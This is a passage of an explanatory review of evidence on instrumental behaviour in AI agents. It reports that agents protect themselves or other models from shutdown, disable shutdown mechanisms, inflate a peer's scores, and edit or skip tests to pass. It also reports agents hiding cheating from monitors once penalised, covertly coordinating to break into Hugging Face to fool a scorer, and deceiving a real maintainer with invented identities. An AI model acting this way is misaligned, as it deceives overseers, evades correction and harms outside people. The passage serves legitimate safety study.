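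All seven models tested showed significant rates of what the researchers call peer preservation, which means protecting another model from shutdown. Some raised the other model's scores above the shutdown threshold, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied the model to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of runs where it had previously worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown and arguing that the other model deserved a chance to appeal.

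The agents were told to assess the other model accurately or manage its files as instructed, and this behaviour made them worse at that task. They were still using instrumental links, because giving a false mark was a means of keeping the other model running. Their reason for pursuing that outcome remains unexplained. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers suggest several possible causes, including role-playing, patterns in the training text, safety training that extended the idea of harm too far, or a real preference for preservation.

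*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found the same general pattern. It also tested a version in which the AI colleague was replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a poor assessment. Across the four models in this comparison, there was no significant difference between how much they protected humans and how much they protected AI systems. This is evidence against the explanation that AI systems are especially loyal to each other, and it fits the explanation that they have an exaggerated concern about harming others. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally protected others less, so this behaviour doesn't simply increase with capability.

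Many of the models evidently knew that they were departing from their instructions. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it both recognised the conflict and gave a justification in its written reasoning. To test whether the agent inflated the other model's mark to protect it, an experimenter could guarantee that model's survival regardless of the mark. If the agent then marked honestly, it had inflated the mark for the other model's sake.

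In a study by the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, agents had only to explore their computer environment, so they had no task that a shutdown could interrupt. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German news report, agents from 17 models sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. They did so more often when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part. An explicit ban reduced the rate, but not to zero.

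The third check is that resistance should disappear when there is no task to protect. Here, resistance was common without a task, and an unrelated task almost eliminated it. It became more common again when the task triggered the shutdown. Presenting the shutdown as routine also reduced resistance considerably. Agents with nothing else to do may have taken the impending shutdown as the subject of the scene and responded as characters in a story would. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), an interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, mentions the agents' emotional language, including talk of murder. Such language fits this explanation, but it would also fit a learned concern for other agents.

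Protectiveness toward another agent can also make a model protect itself. In the Californian experiment, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. In some runs, models reasoned that their partner would suffer if they disappeared. An unexplained concern for others can therefore lead a model to preserve itself as a means of serving their interests.

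### Resistance without a goal in training

Training could also make a model resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to whether resisting is useful. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples that would change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Their eight target behaviours included resisting shutdown. They found 6,575 such datasets in total, and many had similar effects on models other than the small one used in the search.

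A typical dataset contained about 150 questions and answers. After training a model on a dataset, Ye and colleagues asked it questions designed to reveal the target behaviour and had another model score the replies. Machine learning researchers who looked at a selection of datasets predicted their effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time.

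A model can learn to resist shutdown in this way without working out that survival helps it achieve anything. In a staged test, its behavior would look the same as that of a model that reasons from its goals. Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for datasets with these effects, so their search can't show how often this happens by accident. They also measured what models wrote in reply to questions, not what the models did with tools. Accidental effects of this general kind do occur. Ye and colleagues cite a set of business examples that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

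The three checks could help separate the two causes. Resistance that came from such data should often continue after the agent has finished its task, whereas resistance meant to get the task done should stop. An explicit ban would be less informative, because a model that learned to resist from such data might still be able to follow an instruction not to.

### When the agent suspects a test

Staged situations often look artificial, and a model that notices may behave differently. For example, if it thinks someone is testing its honesty, it may avoid an action it would otherwise take, and the measured rate of that action would then be too low. As Palisade notes in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Anthropic found more self-preservation in runs where models wrote that they believed the situation was real.

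Suspicion can also make the rate too high, because a model that treats the test as a puzzle may take the unintended link to be the intended solution. In the DeepMind test, Gemini's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle and that the real challenge was to finish the maths despite it. This idea appeared in 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply at once. When the instructions had told it in advance to allow shutdown, there were far fewer such runs, and the idea appeared in 89% of them.

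Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. The measured rate is then

a × rate when suspicious + (1 − a) × rate when not suspicious.

When a model suspects that it is being tested, we can't tell whether the measured rate of blackmail is too high or too low unless we know how suspicion changes its behavior. Suppose a model would use blackmail in 40% of the situations it believed were real, and it suspects a test half of the time. If suspicion makes it cautious and lowers its rate to 4%, the experiment measures 22%. If it instead treats suspected tests as a game and its rate rises to 80%, the experiment measures 60%.

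Sorting runs by whether the model mentions a test only partly solves this problem, because a model can suspect a test without writing so, and the runs in which it mentions one may differ in other ways. Ruan and colleagues saw no signs of such suspicion in their models' reasoning but acknowledge that this can't rule it out. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* included a version that stated that the scenario was an evaluation, which at least lets the experimenters control what the model is told. However, a model that knows it is being tested may still have to guess what the testers want to see.

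Comparing two versions of a scenario controls for a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model is equally suspicious of both and suspicion affects its behaviour in the same way in each. Palisade's comparison of runs with and without a warning that the model would never run again probably fails this condition, because the warning both raised the stakes and made the scenario less believable.

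## What has been seen in training runs and real use

Training runs and ordinary capability tests avoid one weakness of staged scenarios, because the score is real and nobody invented the situation to tempt the agent. But when an agent cheats in training, researchers rarely have a control run that differs only in lacking the unintended link. Outsiders also learn only about cases that someone noticed and an organisation chose to publish.

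### Plans that models wrote down

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, about a reasoning model they had trained on coding tasks. Such a model writes out its thinking before it acts. Its reward depended on passing tests, and some of the training environments had unintended flaws. The model learned to end a program before the tests could run, or to have the tests skipped, and did so across many tasks. It often wrote this plan openly in its reasoning, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

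Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o look for runs that used these two hacks. It caught 95% of them when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. A model acting purely from habit would not need to write out a plan, so the written plans are some evidence of means-end reasoning. But when OpenAI penalised thoughts about cheating, the model learned to leave them out and went on cheating, so writing the plan down was not essential to the behaviour.

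METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found similar behaviour in finished models. According to its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. On one research task it cheated every time. METR thought the rates probably differed because the research tasks let the agent see the code that calculated its score. An agent that can read this code can find unintended ways to raise its score without trial and error.

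After o3 had cheated, METR also asked it whether its approach matched what the user intended. It said no all ten times. These answers make it unlikely that o3 cheated because it couldn't tell what the user wanted. They don't show that o3 thought about the user's wishes while it was working, since METR asked only afterwards.

### From knowing about a hack to using it

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic followed a model from reading about hacks to using them. They deliberately gave it the knowledge, but the coding environments were real ones from the training of Claude. The experiment went as follows:

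1. They took a model that had learned to predict text and continued its training on a mixture that included invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tests.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where those methods worked.
3. The model tried the methods, earned reward for them and came to use them regularly.
4. They tested it in other situations, where they had never rewarded misconduct.

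As with agents trained from scratch, reward can strengthen only what a model tries, so it matters whether the model has read about a hack. Suppose a model that hasn't would try the hack once in a million attempts at a task, and a model that has would try it once in a hundred. Over 1,000 attempts, the uninformed model has a 0.1% chance of trying the hack, while the informed one almost certainly will, after which reward alone can make it a habit.

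Other misconduct rose around the time the model learned to reward hack. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of runs. A weaker detector would make it easier to keep hacking, so these attempts could have been part of a plan to do so. But the model also became more likely to cooperate with malicious people, which would not have earned it any reward.

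MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. In support of this, they found that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable removed most of the other misconduct, though the model still hacked. The sabotage may therefore have come from a broad change in character rather than from the model working out what would protect its future hacks.

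### When cheating changes the measurement

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to disrupt attempts to measure what models can do. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

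When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual method, gave about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

How cheating is scored can determine whether a task falls within a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly twice and cheating five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if we discard the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the usual method, which counts cheating as failure, and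 within it under the other two.

In its post, METR gives no overall percentage for how often the model cheated, but says the detected rate was higher than for any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. METR also says that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which means every otherwise usable attempt at those tasks involved detected cheating. We can't infer the overall rate from the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, because the higher figure is extrapolated far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

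None of the three figures shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is fair if the aim is to measure honest work, but the model might have solved the task if the unintended link had been unavailable. METR considers none of the figures robust and notes that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated in more than one step, first acting to get information that would help it cheat. In one task, it used trial submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. In 2025, o3 had cheated mostly where it could already see the scoring code.

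### The Hugging Face incident

A month later, OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its instructions were to use one specified weakness, with a warning that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets, an agent couldn't get the flag through the specified weakness, so there was no intended way to pass.

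METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

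Before the attack, the agents had already worked out what the flags were without using the specified weakness. They did not think this was enough. From the published paper on ExploitGym, they had concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag that they had obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and for information about how it worked. They hoped to find some of that information in private data at Hugging Face, such as the records of earlier test runs. The link they had in mind was roughly this:

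access to Hugging Face → information about the scorer → a way to deceive it → passing score

The agents were trying to get around a check that did not exist. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read the agents' records, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags. Like the coding models that searched for answers in an environment with none to find, these agents acted on a false belief about what would raise their score. An agent can therefore put a lot of effort into exploiting a link without understanding its environment well.

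### What the agents were after

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
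| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis found that the main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records in about 30. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and notes that the two motives were often hard to separate.

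Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's account puts more emphasis on the scorer. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect that there was a legitimate solution to steal.

Some of the agents' decisions clearly depended on whether an action would help, as means-end reasoning predicts. One agent had prepared a risky test of the scorer just before submitting its work. It estimated that the test had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its result, so it gave up the idea. Another, which coordinated much of the work, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the target programs. When the agents it had assigned to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. METR cautions that the record ends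 shortly afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of time.

Other agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that made one of the main breakthroughs hoped to find something new in old records and to help the wider group. METR found that many agents acted on a general hope of discovering something interesting.

A wish to raise their own scores doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior either. Many agents shared discoveries when doing so brought them no benefit, and some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task. A few of these may have had nothing to lose, because agents that had already seen their flag thought the scorer would disqualify them. One such agent reasoned that its own utility was probably near zero, so it made sense to sacrifice its run. But agents also said plainly that they wanted to help their "peers". One researcher told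 METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could account for this.

The agents also understood what they were supposed to do. In the samples METR checked, they often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR saw no case where an agent decided that the attack was intended. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, so for most of them, knowing that the attack was off limits did not outweigh its apparent usefulness.

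METR studied only agents that had exchanged messages, so these proportions don't describe all the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000, only 6% exchanged messages. The rest may have had solvable tasks or smaller budgets, or may never have come across the messages, so we can't assume they saw the same opportunity and declined it. OpenAI also chose the period that METR examined and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions.

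### Rival readings of the incident

The simplest reading is that the agents wanted a passing score and used whatever seemed likely to produce one. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff took part in the investigation, finds this plausible but notes that nobody observed the motive directly. The commenter adds that the incident doesn't establish that seeking scores leads to a lasting pursuit of power and then to a takeover, though that story may be coherent.

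In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted in October, Arepo (2026) goes further and rejects the concept, partly because its definition is so unclear. Arepo argues that even on the most favourable interpretation, instrumental convergence has been a poor high-level guide to how AI systems behave, and criticises how people in AI safety have applied the idea to the Hugging Face attack.

The attack is weak evidence for convergence, because convergence is a claim about agents with different goals, and these agents all had nearly the same one. Information about the ExploitGym scorer is also useful only to an agent that expects that scorer to judge it.

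But the agents also sought credentials, better internet access and other agents' help, which would be useful for many tasks. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials. Unlike the agents in some staged tests, these agents had not been given the goal of acquiring such things. The incident therefore supports the idea that an agent with an ordinary, limited goal can seek general resources as a means to it. It does not support the stronger claim that most possible goals would lead to the same behaviour, and nothing in it suggests that the agents wanted those resources for anything beyond the test and the other agents taking it.

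In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) suggests another way such behaviour could arise. Training might give models a tendency to seek power whether or not it is useful. Models are also much better at some well-defined tasks, such as hacking, than at judging whether an action would help a larger plan, so they might carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. The agents that broke into a company to learn about a check that did not exist, and those that joined without a clear idea of what they would gain, fit this description fairly well. The agents that abandoned useless steps fit it less well.

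A text on the philosopher Boudry's Substack also rejects the claim that instrumental convergence must appear once a system is intelligent enough, though it takes seriously the danger that models will imitate human self-preservation. It argues that programmers should make every objective conditional, so that a system pursues it only until someone in charge says otherwise. But the ExploitGym instructions already contained a condition, that only the specified weakness would count, and many agents tried to get around it. Such a condition restrains an agent only if training has made the agent respect it.

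Telling whether the agents acted from a learned habit or reasoned from a goal would require their training history. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, a question outside the scope of METR's own investigation. The question matters because the July attack had precedents. OpenAI's technical report dates unexpected communication between agents to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. If some of those earlier agents scored well through such behaviour, training may have strengthened their methods, and later agents could then have used the same methods partly out of habit.

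### How often it happens

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a case with a known number of runs, which is better evidence of frequency than a single incident. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

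In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American, AISI's report called this case the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

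The overall rate of 8% hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The runs in this test were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so some of the nine runs may repeat one agent's idea. Even if the runs had been independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and the dependence between them makes it even less certain.

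The other 112 runs show that open internet access and missing filters do not make such behaviour inevitable, even in models capable of it. But an agent may have stayed within bounds because it was making progress in the intended way, never thought of involving outsiders, or considered it and decided against it. Only the last is restraint, and a count of unsanctioned actions doesn't distinguish between these cases. The clean record of the five other models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that would act this way in a quarter of its runs has about a 7% chance of not doing so in any of nine.

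AISI concludes that the agents took these actions to complete their task. It never told them to deceive anyone, but it also didn't forbid using the internet in this way. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, which gave it a stronger reason to look elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

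AISI also can't yet say when the agents realised that they were acting in the real world, or how far they thought they were in a fictional test. An agent that believes it is deceiving a simulated person is still using deception as a means, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and it has since begun checking earlier tests for similar behaviour. Cases with less obvious signs could have gone unnoticed, so the number of known incidents may partly depend on how closely people have looked. The 8% figure also shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask an agent to break into a network.

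### Whether newer models do it more

Developers have reported improvements from one generation of models to the next. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. OpenAI reported that 2.1% of GPT-5's answers were deceptive in conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for o3. OpenAI's figures cover a broader category than reward hacking, including cases where a model claims to have done work it has not done.

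The trend did not continue in every later model. METR found a record rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentions that OpenAI reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

These comparisons come from different tests and count different kinds of behaviour, so they can't be combined into a single trend. A developer can reduce cheating on coding tests without affecting what an agent does elsewhere, and a more capable agent may attempt things that older models could not do.

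A falling rate of detected cheating could also mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer of these problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's 2025 experiment, in which a penalised model stopped mentioning its hacks but kept using them, shows that this worry is realistic. To tell real improvement from better concealment, evaluators would need detection methods that developers had not used in training.

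## Measured failures to use available means

Incident reports describe the links that agents used. To measure how often agents fail to use a helpful link, researchers need tasks where they know one exists. An agent may not discover the link, may know about it but not act on it, or may act on it in only some attempts. Most of these tests involve links that the designers wanted the agent to use. The results are still relevant to unintended links, because an agent that neglects useful steps it is meant to take seems unlikely to carry out a long plan that nobody asked for.

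### Not discovering the link

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, directly tests whether an agent can discover what its actions do by trying them in unfamiliar environments. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), as revised in April, reports that the best frontier model at the March release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation's later results pages give 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

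Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model acts in the environments. This is the fair figure to compare with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Some of its failures with the standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of earlier discoveries rather than failing to make them.

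Language-model agents scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 in March, but within six months they had shown that they can learn causal links by acting. Exploring is the whole task in ARC-AGI-3, whereas a coding agent making good progress on a repair has much less reason to look for other ways to pass the tests. A high ARC-AGI-3 score therefore doesn't show that a coding agent would find them.

If agents fail because they don't know what causes what, telling them should help. In experiments from October 2026, Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference next May, gave language-model agents different kinds of information about their environments. The agents did household tasks in a text simulation and handled customer requests for a shop and an airline. These were their success rates:

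| What the agent received | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the environment | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| Predictions from observed sequences | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| The true causal structure | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| Song and Cai's full method | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

Supplying the true causal structure raised the agent's successes on the 134 household tasks from 56 to 57. The shop figures match a rise from 8 to 11 successes out of 21, so that larger gain may be only three tasks. Song and Cai advise against treating such results as precise rankings. Their description of the experiments doesn't name the language model, so it is impossible to tell whether a current one would do better.

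The full method works out the causal structure from records of earlier actions, then uses it to check each action the agent proposes. If a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict, the agent must revise the action. The full method did better than an agent that was only given the true structure, so the checks probably mattered more than the knowledge. In a separate comparison on the customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75%. The agents had the same causal information in both versions, so without the highlighting they had evidently not been using all of it.

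A study of much simpler systems also found that knowing a system's causal structure isn't enough to avoid unsafe actions. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, trained small neural networks, not language models, to predict the effects of actions in artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables. A planner used the predictions to reject unsafe actions. Its violation rate was scored on a scale where 0 is the rate of a planner that knows the system exactly and 1 is the rate of a planner that assumes nothing will change. The best network scored 0.246 on the smaller systems. Giving it the true causal graph made almost no difference (0.236), because it had already learned the graph correctly. The remaining mistakes came from misjudging how strongly the variables affected each other, or similar details that a graph leaves out.

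Causal structure was most useful for unfamiliar actions. When the planner had to consider setting two variables at once, which never happened in training, the network that learned a graph scored 0.18 and the best network without one scored 0.28 (lower is better). Unintended links often involve unfamiliar combinations of actions, so a good causal model would matter most for them.

### Knowing without doing

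An agent can also work out the best action, write it down and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) with three sizes of Gemma2, a family of open models from Google. In each game, the model had 50 turns to press buttons that gave random rewards with different averages. To do well, it had to try enough buttons to find a good one and then keep pressing it.

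The models stopped trying new buttons too early. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried fewer than half. They mostly kept pressing the best button they had found, which Schmied and colleagues call greedy behaviour.

To check whether the largest model could work out a better choice than the one it made, the researchers asked it to write out a standard algorithm for such games and follow it. The algorithm scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed, and the player presses the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one 21% of the time. The paper's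 introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.

This gap limits what we can infer from a model's written reasoning. A model that describes an unintended link might still not use it, just as these models did not use the button they had identified as best. The theorems about world models don't rule this out, because they apply to agents that already do well on their goals.

Schmied and colleagues made the two smaller models less greedy through reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the results of their own reasoning and actions. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried about 12% more of the buttons. A bonus during training for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Similar training at noughts and crosses raised its average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. The researchers measured the gap between calculation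 and action on the largest model, which they didn't train, so these results don't show how far training would close that gap.

The largest model came close to the algorithm's performance without further training when the experimenters had it try every button once at the start. It could use information about the buttons but did not seek it out on its own. An agent like this might miss an unintended link that it would readily use if someone pointed it out. This is consistent with staged tests in which hints raised the rate of scheming.

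Schmied and colleagues expect larger models to have the same weaknesses but did not test any frontier models. Gemma2 was released in 2024, before most developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Newer models have had much more of the kind of training that reduced the problem in this study, so the 58% figure is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### Measuring how hard a model tries

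A low score on a task can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first testing each skill that a task requires on its own. They then predict how well the model would do if it used those skills fully, and define

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

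A model scores 1 if it does as well as its skills allow, even if those skills are poor, and 0 if it does no better than it would by choosing at random.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the experimenters recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task thousands of times. Each time, they added errors of the recorded sizes to the blocks' true heights, picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and calculated the true height of a tower made from them.

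Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the simulation predicts 17 cm for a model with these measuring skills. If the model's towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the predicted 2 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

The other tasks were dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances, and doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of what their skills allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

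Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another. The typical error for a 10 cm block was 1 cm, so one measurement of each could not show which was taller. Averaging 25 measurements would have reduced the error to 0.2 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not.

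Everitt and colleagues also tried changing Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But with five blocks, even the encouraged model fell far short of the performance expected from its skills. The models kept roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Goal-directedness was also distinct from ability, since GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them.

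One explanation is that the models had other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model trained this way would stop measuring before it had the best estimate. In that case, the models knew that more measurements would lead to a taller tower and could have taken them, but a trained habit outweighed this. This is the fourth condition for exploiting a link, and developers can change the habit whenever they want more persistent agents.

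Models trained to reason at length often invented the environment's replies, which made a systematic comparison impractical. Later agents have been far more persistent at gathering information than the models that measured a block once and moved on. In one case, agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system's behaviour becomes weaker evidence of its goals as the system becomes more capable. It mentions research on models that underperform in tests, arguably to avoid modification. If a model did poorly on the block tasks for that reason, its low score would be an example of instrumental behaviour. Nothing in the 2025 results suggests this, and a habit of stopping early explains them more simply.

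### Using a link in some attempts but not others

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail in ways that serve no goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

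Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. Three results stand out:

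- **Length of reasoning.** The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This was true in every setting they tested.
- **Difficulty and size.** On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.
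- **Learning to optimise.** The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Harder questions take longer to think about, which could explain the effect of length. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the effect comes from the questions and shows little about the models. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet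 4, so longer reasoning doesn't always make a model less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. This would be reassuring about long instrumental plans, which need many steps to go right. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it completes a 20-step plan only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan 82% of the time. Most of the protection that unreliability gives is therefore lost if the agent becomes a fairly small amount more reliable, or if it can notice a mistake and try again. Unreliability also gives little protection when the instrumental link is short, such as editing a test.

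The measure has drawn criticism because it describes only the mix of errors, not their number. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors, so it could pursue a goal very effectively.

The paper's own scoring of software tasks shows how this happens. It compares the tests a program passes with a perfect result. For a single test that the model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

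error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

A model that passes the test in 90% of attempts therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for one that passes in 10%, so the more dependable model scores as more incoherent.

The same arithmetic applies to unintended links. Suppose a coding agent edits the tests in 30% of its attempts, and the programmer never wants it to. The error is 0.3 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so 70% of the error is inconsistency, but the programmer will still find edited tests in three projects out of ten.

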